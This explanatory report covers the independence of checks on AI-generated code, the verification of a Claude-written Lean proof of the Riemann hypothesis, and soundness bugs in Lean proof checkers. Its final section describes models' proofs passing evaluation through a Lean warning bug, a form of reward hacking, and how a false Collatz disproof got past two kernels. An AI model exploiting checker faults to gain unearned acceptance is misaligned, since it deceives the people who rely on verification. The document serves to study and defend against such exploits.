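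The reply is convincing on these points, but Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the one problem they studied. They acknowledged that no controlled experiment had shown whether a stricter development process would reduce joint failures.

### Language models as the programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, tools such as Claude Code and Codex that let a model write and run programs. Using 23 models and three programming languages, the agents made 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 screening tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

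That ratio of 3.7 understates how much the programs' failures overlapped, because the count includes each input only once, however many programs fail on it. Two or more of the Pascal programs failed on 419 inputs, when about three would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs from different agents. In 158 of these pairs both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those they failed on exactly the same inputs.

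The most common mistake was again geometrical. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of errors, in which the specification left open how to compare angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a shared misunderstanding of geometry.

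Voting in groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for using the method with coding agents. Much of this improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the average without voting. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and about a third of the groups still failed on some inputs.

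Results from a single specification are weak evidence about programming in general. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether each pair of the remaining programs failed the same tests more often than expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 5 of 10 tests, they would share an average of 2.5 failures by chance.

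On ordinary inputs, 65.9 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 71.8 percent did. The two figures are hard to compare because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which makes the same degree of overlap easier to detect. The calculation also treats all tests as equally difficult, so some of the overlap may come from hard tests rather than from habits the models share. Overlap caused by hard tests, which is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model, still lets errors through.

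A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent. Nogueira and colleagues compared such gains with what voting would have achieved if failures were independent:

| How the voting programs were chosen | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
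| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

Changing the model therefore matters much more than changing the language or the prompt. But voting among programs from different models achieved only 44 percent of the possible gain. Many of the twelve models were small or old, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The study also left out problems that were too easy or too hard for a separate set of generated programs.

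It is unclear whether stronger models make more distinctive mistakes. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues that found, across many pairs of models, that errors became more alike as capability rose. If Goel and colleagues' finding holds for writing and checking programs, replacing a checker with a more capable model could make it better on average but less independent of the generator.

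### Models that test other models' code

Measuring how often a model's tests miss errors in model-written code gives more direct evidence about checkers than measuring how often programs fail together. Sion and April planted 46 faults, each a single change to a correct program, in three small services. The tests that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote alongside its own code caught 85.1 percent of them. A second instance of the same model, working in a fresh conversation, caught 95.4 percent. It wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, then added more.

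The second instance did better mainly because its tests covered more cases. In one service, customers could repeat a payment request without paying twice, and this protection had to hold across a user's login sessions. The generator's code did this correctly, but its tests didn't check it, so they passed a faulty version that protected only a single session. The overall difference comes from a few such faults, and the two sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46.

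When GPT-5.5 replaced the second Claude instance, it caught 85.1 percent, no more than the generator's own tests did. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task, so the result does not show that a different provider's model is a worse choice in general.

The generator's programs were all correct, so the experiment could not show whether its tests would repeat its own misreadings. Konstantinou and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they used mistakes that models had made themselves. The tests missed even more of these faults when the faulty code was already in the conversation, so seeing the code can make a test writer less independent. But the tests never triggered some of the missed faults, so not every miss was a test repeating the code's mistake.

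Ghanem proposes a ratio that would separate shared mistakes from ordinary weakness in a checker:

miss rate on the generator's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors that somebody else planted

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the checker tends to miss the errors this generator makes. If a checker misses 5 percent of planted errors but 40 percent of the generator's own, the ratio is 8. Sion and April's experiment provides only the denominator, the miss rate on planted errors. Konstantinou and colleagues studied other models and selected faults that were hard to find, so combining the two sets of results would not give a meaningful ratio.

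### Judging independence in practice

Without such measurements, people have to judge a check by how somebody produced it. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what one would point to if somebody disputed the verdict. They distinguish seven sources of authority:

- a specification;
- the current code or its existing tests;
- another implementation;
- an earlier version of the program;
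- criteria that a person supplies for the occasion;
- a model's own knowledge;
- general signs of failure, such as a crash.

The form of a check does not show where its verdict came from. A leap-year test that expects "false" for 1900 looks the same whether its author took the answer from the Gregorian rule or a model recalled it from training. Likewise, a model asked to judge an output may be applying a specification or guessing. Mughal and Bilal also grade other implementations by how independent they are. They rank an independently developed reference program highest, a comparison among existing programs next, and agreement among programs from one model lowest. The results on voting support that lowest ranking.

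Sion and April instead look at how an organisation arranges the work. They adapt three requirements from an engineering standard for critical software. The checker should not share the generator's conversation, reasoning or tests. The generator's process should not be able to start, configure or stop the checker. The checker should also gain nothing from the generator's success.

Ghanem argues that such arrangements can give false confidence, because two fully separate companies may license the same model or use models trained on much of the same public code. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a particular generator and checker together, and lists six things they may share: training data, model family, training procedure and vendor, software tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing another vendor changes only some of these. A proof checker or conventional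 program analyser differs more from the generator than another vendor's model does, because it does not rely on a language model's judgement.

Much of this advice is still untested:

| Framework | What its authors measured | What they argue without measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Mughal and Bilal | How 83 studies obtained their verdicts; just over half used no specification | That some sources of authority deserve more trust than others |
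| Sion and April | How a fresh conversation and another provider's model affected the detection of 46 planted faults | That separate management and incentives make checks more reliable |
| Ghanem | No new data | That models from one family will fail together when they write, defend and test software |

Human reviewers can also repeat a model's mistakes. Ghanem points out that reviewers who read a model's verdict before forming an opinion may adopt its assumptions, and recommends that they reach their own judgement first. Ghanem also leaves decisions about the specification to people. Checking a program against its specification cannot reveal a mistake in the specification itself, which is especially dangerous when the same model writes both.

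## A case report on the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had made it with Claude, the company's AI model, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, with no readable paper. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library declared "full confidence" in the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read 17 million lines in that time, so the maintainers relied on a series of automatic checks.

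### How Lean checks a proof

Programmers use types such as "whole number" or "text" to say what kind of thing an expression is, and a compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a term (an expression) of that type. LambdaClass's *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* lists the main correspondences. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

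Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold. The second line is the proof. Lean's kernel, which makes the final check, works out the type of the proof piece by piece:

- The function takes an input `h` of type "P and Q".
- The second half of that pair, `h.2`, has type Q, and the first half, `h.1`, has type P.
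- The new pair therefore has type "Q and P".
- The whole function has type "if P and Q, then Q and P", which is the statement, so the kernel accepts.

If the author had written the pair in its original order, its type would have been "P and Q", and the proof would have failed.

Terms for hard theorems are too long to write by hand, so authors use tactics, which are programs that construct the term for them. A bug in a tactic does no harm as long as the kernel checks the finished term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with only the machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic.

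A proof can also use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one sorts objects into classes, related objects belong to the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any type that has one.

Anyone can declare more axioms, including false ones, so the kernel's acceptance of a proof shows only that the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses.

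Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends on the statement, the term and the axioms, not on who wrote the term, how many earlier attempts failed or whether anyone understands the result. It would treat a proof from Claude the same as an identical one from a famous number theorist, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to decide whether to trust Claude.

Compiling a Lean project runs code that its author wrote, which could in principle interfere with the check. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive and recommends stricter checks for both.

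### Seventeen million lines and four questions

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) and encodes information about the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. If he was right, mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any limit with the smallest possible margin of error.

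Alpöge described his proof only in fragments, in a four-page note. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument and that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument in three steps. Tools from across number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over primes. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would violate that bound, so none exists. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2.

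Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published advice on AI-generated Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, and readers disagreed about how much that code proved. Buzzard proposed four questions, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

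1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

### Reading the statement

Alpöge did not write his own formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. His main theorem uses a one-line definition that already existed in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. It has five clauses:

- `∀ (s : ℂ)`: the claim covers every complex number s.
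- `riemannZeta s = 0`: it applies where the zeta function is zero.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`: s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number. (Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 starts at 1.)
- `s ≠ 1`: s is not 1.
- `s.re = 1 / 2`: under these conditions, the real part of s is one half.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests such clauses by removing them. The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, so without the third clause, s = −2 would be a counterexample to the statement.

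The definition has a clause about 1 because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no value at 1. Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. An early version of the definition had no such clause, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been trivially false. Since the value is not 0, the definition means the same with or without the clause.

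The result then depends on `riemannZeta` being the real zeta function. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a Lean proof of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry", where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A reader soon pointed to a comment in the code marking its zeta function as a stub. Such code can compile without any `sorry` and still prove nothing about the real zeta function.

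Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ruled out a substitution of this kind in Alpöge's release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

The release proves four more theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathlib had no statement of these extensions, so the release supplied its own definitions, which a reader has to check. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They would be false if they included real part 0, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros there. In all, a reader has to understand only about twenty lines.

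### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Compiling turns the source code into terms and sends them to the kernel. Until someone compiles it, Lean code is only text that looks like a proof. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines it had generated for Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he would not comment on the proof until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

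Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 modules (Lean source files) of the Riemann proof without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. According to the joint statement, dozens of people had done the same by the next day.

A Lean proof can compile even if it depends on a theorem whose proof is just `sorry`, or on an axiom that somebody added to make the proof easy. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and any `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom. Sutherland ran it on all five of Alpöge's theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

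Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that compiled but that the audit can catch. The list of axioms included a fourth, which made the theorem depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

According to the manual, low-level code can add theorems that the kernel has never checked, so a hostile author could still try to bypass the audit. Sutherland therefore ran a separate program that reads the compiled files and sends every proof through Lean's kernel again. All 175,187 modules had passed by about 18:17 UTC.

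### Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy

A statement that looks right may not be the one that Lean checked. Lean lets authors define new notation and reuse familiar names, so a line that reads `RiemannHypothesis` could refer to something trivial defined in another file. Nobody can search 17 million lines by eye for tricks like this.

A tool called comparator deals with the problem in four steps:

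1. Someone other than the generator writes a "challenge" file, which contains the intended statement with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof inside a sandbox, where its code cannot reach the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished terms to a data file.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proved statement matches the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that a kernel accepts it.

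The tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns users not to compile the submitted code before running the tool, because doing so might alter the challenge file.

For the Riemann proof, the challenge contained the five statements and imported only Mathlib. Comparator confirmed that these statements matched those in the proof. A second implementation of the same comparison, part of the proof checker con-leche, finished at 21:19 UTC and also confirmed the match. The comparison shows only that the formal statements are the same, so a person still has to read the definition to check that they express the Riemann hypothesis.

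### Running other kernels on the exported proof

All these results would mean little if the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes a false disproof of another famous conjecture that got past both the kernel and an outdated version of the separate checker nanoda that summer. Maier points out that some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual preliminary checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

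Volunteers therefore ran several other kernels. They mostly used the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains definitions and proof terms but no code that runs. By late evening on 20 November Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | compiled modules | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, written in Rust | export | accepted in 28 minutes |
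| con-leche, current version | export | accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | compiled modules | accepted all, five of them after he raised a step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | export | no verdict |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Barr and colleagues allow for this case by letting an oracle be undefined on some inputs. The joint statement of 21 November lists con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof. Other checkers accepted it later, including one in C# and one in Java.

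Most of the separations described in the previous section were in place. Mathlib's contributors had written the main statement, different people had written the kernels in different programming languages, and exporting the proof prevented the generator from interfering with the verdict.

But the checks were not entirely independent of Claude. Sutherland ran his with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude also wrote con-leche under close human supervision, along with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. This matters much less here than in a review that relied on a model's opinion, where it would be a serious weakness. A kernel's result does not depend on who runs it, dozens of people who compiled the code got the same export file, and a human programmer, Chris Bailey, wrote nanoda.

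Deliberate deception also looks unlikely. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, wrote in December in *Riemann con leche* that he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. An exploit here would also have had to fool several different kernels with the same file.

### The runs that took longer

Three runs had not finished when Sutherland updated his page on the evening of 20 November. Lean's default kernel and a hardened "paranoid" version were each checking the export on a single thread, and comparator was waiting for its kernels. According to Maier, none had produced a result by the morning of 22 November, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for the comparator run. The joint statement had already listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, though this may refer to the earlier pass through the compiled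 modules.

By then comparator had completed a run on a proof of Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers had derived the inequality by combining Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code.

On 26 November, comparator completed a run on the five theorems themselves, using a shorter version of the proof. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude the day before to rewrite the 17 million lines as about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the run took five hours. Comparator confirmed that all five statements matched, and all six kernels accepted the proof: Lean's default and paranoid kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had to run comparator without its sandbox, but Sutherland's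 runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

Rubinstein lists no completed comparator run for the original. It passed his own checks, which finished on 21 November and covered compilation, axioms, a second pass through Lean's kernel, and nanoda. The two versions use different releases of Mathlib. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis reads the same in both, but some of the lower-level definitions behind it differ, and Sutherland had not formally checked that they are equivalent. The result for the short version therefore does not strictly replace the missing comparator run for the long one. Either proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

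### A prose proof released the same day

On 20 November Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, also intended to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months, and Vakil released it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had sent him problems they had found in the proof using AI models.

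These reports are not final, because AI models can flag gaps that are not there and authors can sometimes repair real ones. But they show how much easier it is to check a Lean proof than one written for human readers. Months of expert reading had not settled whether Masullo's argument worked, since a reader who finds no error may have missed one. Checkers went through every step of the Lean proof within a day, though it is vastly longer.

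Any gap in Alpöge's drafts would have shown up as a compilation error or an extra axiom, and he could keep working until none were left. Masullo had no such check, so the public saw his draft while it could still contain mistakes. We therefore can't conclude that Claude's mathematics was more careful than Masullo's.

One advantage of prose is that when somebody reports a problem on a particular page, other mathematicians can read that page, decide whether the objection is right and perhaps learn from the failed step. They learn nothing about why the theorem is true from a successful kernel run. Publishing both formats doesn't necessarily combine their strengths, because the Lean proof may follow a different argument from the paper, as critics say of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

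### Believing a proof that nobody understands

Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the proof from beginning to end. Many mathematicians value a proof mainly for its explanation. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the result to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years.

The kernel checks each step in the same way whether or not anyone understands it, so the lack of understanding is no reason to think that the theorem is false. But understanding would be further evidence, because a number theorist who followed the main idea might notice a conflict with known results that pointed to a flaw in the statement or the kernels. For now, belief in the theorem depends on the formal checks alone.

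The proof has already become easier to study. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the original code. The rest builds the mathematical tools it needs. Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting unused parts, but they could remove only about 8 percent, and their version never compiled. Sernau's team rewrote it instead, and published a longer edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers.

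Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright, so it is a study aid and not yet a second proof.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raised a different objection a week before Alpöge's release. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but doesn't consider himself to know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives in only when compelled. Lean automates the skeptic, but Friedman finds this an unsatisfying substitute because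 mathematicians sharpen their own intuitions by doubting and testing a claim.

Friedman is right that most people who believe the result are trusting others. They rely on Sutherland's log, the people who wrote the kernels and the experts who read Mathlib's definitions. Mathematicians do the same whenever they cite a theorem whose long proof they have never worked through.

A stranger can repeat this check without years of training. Sutherland published the exported proof, and con-leche can check it in under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. According to Jay, an ordinary 12-core computer can build the short version in one to two hours. The Lean Language Reference gives a short list of what must still be trusted: the logic itself, the kernel, comparator and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the challenge file.

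None of this answers Friedman's point about understanding. Someone who repeats the check has better grounds for believing the theorem but still can't explain why it is true.

### An unusually favourable case

The case shows that outsiders can check a proof of this size within days, even when its author cannot explain it. It does not give a false-accept rate, which would require running the same checks on many wrong proofs, including some designed to get past them, and counting how many pass.

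The circumstances were also about as good as they could be. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line of Lean, and experts had examined that line before the proof existed. The problem is so famous that dozens of people volunteered their time and powerful computers. Buzzard noted that, more than a month after their release, many of OpenAI's October papers had not been checked against all four of his questions.

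Some other theorems have formal statements that are hard even to read. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry, also has an AI-generated Lean proof, from the company Axiom. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which also belong to an AI-generated library and include the sporadic groups, those that fit none of the regular families. Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

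## Searches for false proofs that proof checkers accept

People look for faults in a proof checker by trying to break it, usually by getting it to accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who succeeds can get the checker to accept any theorem. A fault that makes this possible is called a soundness bug. According to Breitner, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years, but in 2026, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs, they found a burst of them in Lean's kernel, in other programs that check Lean proofs and in other proof assistants.

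### Why a count of bugs is not a ranking

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin gave Claude Opus 4.6 expert tips and had it look for proofs of `False`. It found seven in Rocq, a proof assistant called Coq until 2025, and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, which are alternative checkers for Lean proofs.

These counts depend on the search as much as on the software. Tips to the model help most where experts already know the weak spots. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, attributes a number of Rocq's past soundness bugs to pattern matching with recursive functions, which Rocq's kernel handles itself. Someone who knows that history could tell a model to start with that part of the kernel.

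Finding no false proofs in one search is also weak evidence about what the next search will find. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to Lean's kernel from July and August. Five fix definite soundness bugs, and a sixth fixes a possible one. At least some of these bugs were probably already in the kernel in March, when Claude found nothing.

Some soundness bugs are more dangerous than others. Three of the five did not affect people who used comparator, the tool that exports a proof and compares it with a trusted statement. Patrick Hulin found one of these three with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit this bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already fake a result in cruder ways. The other two bugs still worked after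 the export, so a false proof could pass comparator too unless the user also ran an alternative checker.

Most people use nanoda and lean4lean as a second check, so a false proof that nanoda accepts does little harm unless the official kernel accepts it too. In July 2026 somebody published a false proof that both nanoda and the official kernel accepted.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

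The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no counterexample.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean project that appeared to disprove it. An AI model had helped write the proof, which contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later.

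Two unrelated faults were involved. To describe them, we need the idea of an inductive type, which an author defines by listing the ways to build its values. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. A nested inductive type refers to itself inside another type, like a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. De Moura's postmortem gives the two faults:

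- Lean's kernel translates a nested type into a simpler auxiliary type. Parameters that none of the type's fields mention disappeared in this translation, so the kernel never checked them.
- Nanoda checked those parameters, but when an expression took one component out of a structure, the old version did not check the name of the structure's type.

The false proof has an invalid expression in the place that Lean's kernel did not check. The old version of Nanoda checked that place but wrongly accepted this one kind of invalid expression.

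Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, and its maintainers had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models had just become strong enough to find them.

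The proof was a demonstration, not an attempt to pass off a false result. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Kumar had found the bug and used it to publicise his company, which relies on a rival proof checker he helped write. Both Claude and people who reviewed the project could tell that it was cheating.

One sign of a problem was that the faulty definition causes an error when written as ordinary Lean code. Lean's front end, which turns source code into terms for the kernel, checks the parameters that the kernel skipped. Kumar's project bypassed the front end by using metaprogramming (Lean programs that construct Lean code) to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

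Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could also bypass the front end by writing compiled files directly or modifying the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself. This is right when authors are hostile, but it also means the front end's extra checks, which would have stopped this proof, cannot count as protection.

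### What a second checker adds

Lean's kernel and nanoda meet most of the conditions for independence. Different people wrote them in different programming languages, and in this case they had different faults. Both still accepted the false proof because it exploited both faults. In the experiments with separately written programs, versions failed together for a different reason: programmers made the same mistakes or found the same inputs difficult.

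Multiplying two checkers' error rates does not give the chance that both will accept a false proof designed to fool them, because those rates apply to proofs that are flawed by accident. Someone who knows a fault in each checker and can exploit both in one proof will get that proof accepted every time, however rare the faults are in ordinary use.

A second checker still makes the attacker's work harder, because the attacker has to find another fault that the same proof can exploit. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a proof could exploit the kernel bug and unrelated bugs in another checker at the same time, and urges users to update nanoda as well as Lean. An old version is especially risky because an attacker can use the public record of a fix to find the fault.

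In 2022 nanoda caught an arithmetic bug in Lean's kernel. A proof that exploits only that bug cannot fool a checker that does the arithmetic correctly. The same was true of several faults that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found in the summer of 2026 with a model specialised in cybersecurity. According to de Moura, nanoda caught them all, including the other bug that could fool comparator.

Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical. Five days after Kumar's release, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The 2022 bug is such a case. Selsam's cases are weaker evidence against him, since Selsam was already looking for kernel faults, and nanoda's verdict confirmed that an alternative checker would have helped. Still, nobody has described a false proof from 2026 that passed both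 the official kernel and a current version of nanoda.

### Accidental exploits and deliberate ones

Breitner has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unasked, and mentions only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look devious. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that a Lean bug had already let through at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, though nobody had asked it to exploit one. One proof was for a problem in the miniF2F benchmark, and the other two were for PutnamBench problems and came from a small, 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

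The fault was in Lean's front end. The `apply?` tactic searches the library for a theorem that would help with the current goal. When the tactic leaves a gap, Lean normally inserts a `sorry` and prints a warning. Before version 4.20.0, a particular type mismatch could suppress the warning, so the tactic appeared to succeed although no theorem had passed the kernel's normal check. An evaluation script that looks only for errors and warnings would count the problem as solved.

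The evaluation wrongly accepted these, but the kernel never approved the theorems. By contrast, the kernel did check Kumar's proof and wrongly accepted it. Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, like the first cases, relied on a fault outside the kernel, this time in a function that extracts pieces of text. The company found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

The DeepSeek proofs also don't show that the model was trying to cheat. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train such models, rewards whatever the checker accepts. A model that happens to use `apply?` in the right circumstances gets the same reward as it would for a real proof, so training can strengthen the habit even if nothing in the model represents it as a trick. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that models trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward, but their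 three examples show only that a model's proofs can benefit from one.

The DeepSeek proofs are counterexamples to Breitner's observation if "exploit" means any use of a bug that produces an unearned success, but not if it means only a deliberate attempt. Someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true should care about the broader meaning, because accepting an invalid proof is just as wrong when the bug was used by accident.

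Intent affects which bugs are likely to cause trouble. A model trying to prove something can accidentally exploit a fault in a common tactic. It is much less likely to accidentally trigger the Collatz bug, which requires a strange definition built by metaprogramming and sent directly to the kernel. The front end and the evaluation script are therefore the first concerns for anyone training a model against Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using current versions of Lean, inspecting each proof's axioms, and applying the strictest available checks during both training and evaluation.

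*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on whether deliberate or accidental exploits will become hard to spot. Max, who has worked on formal methods and cybersecurity, bets that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result, that the proof will pass comparator, and that experts will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean's mathematics library, bets against it.

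They agree that more soundness bugs will appear and that some models will cheat. Max also suspects that OpenAI may have found some of the kernel bugs when a model exploited them during training. But de Moura describes Selsam as helping Lean's developers with a cybersecurity model, which suggests a deliberate search.

Thomas bases his case on the difficulty of making a false proof look normal however someone inspects it. Kumar's definition passed two checkers, but writing it out as source code caused an error, and so did trying to inspect it in the editor. Investigators can also load an exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it without running any of its author's code. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in an enormous project, because models can produce 100 million lines of code and nobody can read them all. The argument is good for proofs that experts examine,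 but they will not examine most AI-generated proofs, and the bet does not cover those.

### Running several checkers

Since October, the command `lake check` has made it easier to check a proof with several checkers. According to de Moura, it exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other checkers and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas an ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer.

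Lean's developers also maintain the Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of alternative checkers that had grown to 36 by December. They added the Collatz exploit to its tests, so a checker with the same fault will fail. More checkers make an attack harder, but the 36 are not all independent. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because it ported the kernel's treatment of inductive types. A proof that exploited the fault could therefore pass both checkers with no extra work. Kumar's proof needed a separate bug only for nanoda.

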